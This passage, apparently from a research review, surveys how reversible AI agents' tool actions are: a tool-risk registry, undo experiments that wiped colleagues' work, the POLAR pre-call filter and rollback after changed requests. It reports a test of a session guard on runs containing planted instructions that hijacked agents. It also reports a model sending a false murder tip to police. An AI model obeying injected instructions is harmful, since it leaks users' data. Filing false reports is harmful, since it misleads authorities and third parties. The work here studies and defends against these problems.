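The registry assigns levels to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. It classifies 333 tools as changing nothing (R0) and 115 as irreversible (R4), so more than half of the 203 tools that change anything count as irreversible. A tool without an entry gets R4 unless a trusted description supports a lower level.

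These ratings are drafts, and a check suggests that many are debatable. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148; 75 ratings matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The sample included all 31 tools rated exactly restorable (R1) in the registry, but Sufi gave that rating to only two. The disagreements involved questions such as whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery. The check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the two authors and, for 139 of the 148 tools, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Still, if the people who wrote the definitions can't apply them consistently, a designer shouldn't expect an agent to do so from a tool's name.

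The right level can also depend on details outside the tool. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain input box but Safari did not, and all three lost text in a richer editor.

### Restoring a file can destroy a colleague's work

In another experiment, an agent saved a copy of a file and edited the original, and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the second writer's work in all four versions of the file. Another rule restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so it left both changes in place for a person to sort out. A merge of the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, the merge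 also left the conflict unresolved.

The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted the table along with the row. By the usual definition the undo was perfect, because the database was exactly as it had been before the agent acted. In Git, a system for tracking versions of files, the agent made a commit and a colleague then added a newer one. Undoing "the last commit" removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's.

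These failures resemble the sushi problem. Restoring the whole file returns it to its starting state, while the merge is meant to produce the inaction baseline, the file as it would be if the agent had never touched it. The test cases show that an exact return can cause harm, but they were few and chosen to expose such failures, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

### When reading gives something away

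An action that changes nothing can still disclose information. For example, fetching a web page can send data to whoever runs the site, because the address can contain that data. The risk depends on what the agent has read earlier, so a fixed label for the tool can't capture it. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's "session guard" therefore raises a call's rating to R4 if the call could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

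The guard was tested on 2,158 recorded runs, some of which contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. Of 47 successful attacks, 29 could be linked to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29, while a simpler rule that treated web visits as ordinary reads would have caught 18. The guard caught the other 11 because it treated web visits as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about three times for every two runs. This was only nine more requests than under the simpler rule. Nobody reran the agents with the guard switched on, so the results don't measure how people would have responded or how much harm the guard would have prevented.

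### Searching for an inverse before each call

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn the search for a way back into a filter for tool calls. For each type of task, a person writes down which tools undo which others and under what conditions. Before the agent makes a change, POLAR searches these rules for a sequence of inverse actions. Each step in the sequence gets a score φ:

| Relation | Score of the step |
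|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | w |
| The action is reversible under a condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an external side effect | 0 |

The weight w, between 0 and 1, expresses the author's confidence in the rule. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. With w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, a compensating step scores 0.855 and passes. A sequence of ten such steps also scores 0.855 and passes, because taking the minimum doesn't add up the losses.

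Kang and colleagues tested the filter with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service. On airline tasks, the four models that did worst without the filter gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the best model fell from 0.660 to 0.541. On shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. There, POLAR most often blocked returns of delivered goods because it classed them as external side effects, even though a customer who requests a return wants that effect.

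The airline gains may not come from the search for inverses. Kang and colleagues repeated the test for one model with only exact inverses allowed. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so the filter blocked nearly every change, but the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. A weak agent apparently does better on these tasks if it changes almost nothing. The experiment measured task reward and didn't check whether the blocked changes would have done harm.

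### The agent's memory and the world

With software agents, it is unusually easy to confuse restoring the agent with undoing its effects on the world. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates an agent's epistemic state, meaning its context and beliefs, from the state of the world. Cutting the agent's context back to an earlier point always restores its epistemic state, but whether the world can be restored depends on what the agent has done. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. Restoring the model to an earlier state could not have removed the tip from the police's records.

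Zhai and colleagues study tasks in which the user changes the request partway through. They sort actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those with an exact inverse, those that a further action can make acceptable, and those that are irreversible. Their method finds the earliest action of the last two kinds that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, reverses or compensates for what followed, and plans again from there. Under their assumptions, this minimises the combined cost of compensation and discarded work. By their definition of "irreversible", no method can fully satisfy the new request if the conflicting action is irreversible.

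They tested this on simulated tasks such as planning an event, with a separate model grading the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the changed request | Quality | Discarded steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

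Going back to the earliest conflict worked about as well as starting again and discarded far fewer steps, though it used about 17 percent more text. However, every changed request contradicted an action that the agent could compensate for, and the tools came with correct reversibility labels. A real agent would have to get those labels from something like Waghmare and Sufi's registry, which contains doubtful entries. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that they focus more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it.

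Zhai and colleagues argue that better planning can't reduce the harm from an action once the agent has taken it, and that designers should change the tools instead. An email program that waits a minute before sending each message makes a mistake easy to undo, but only if somebody notices it within that minute.
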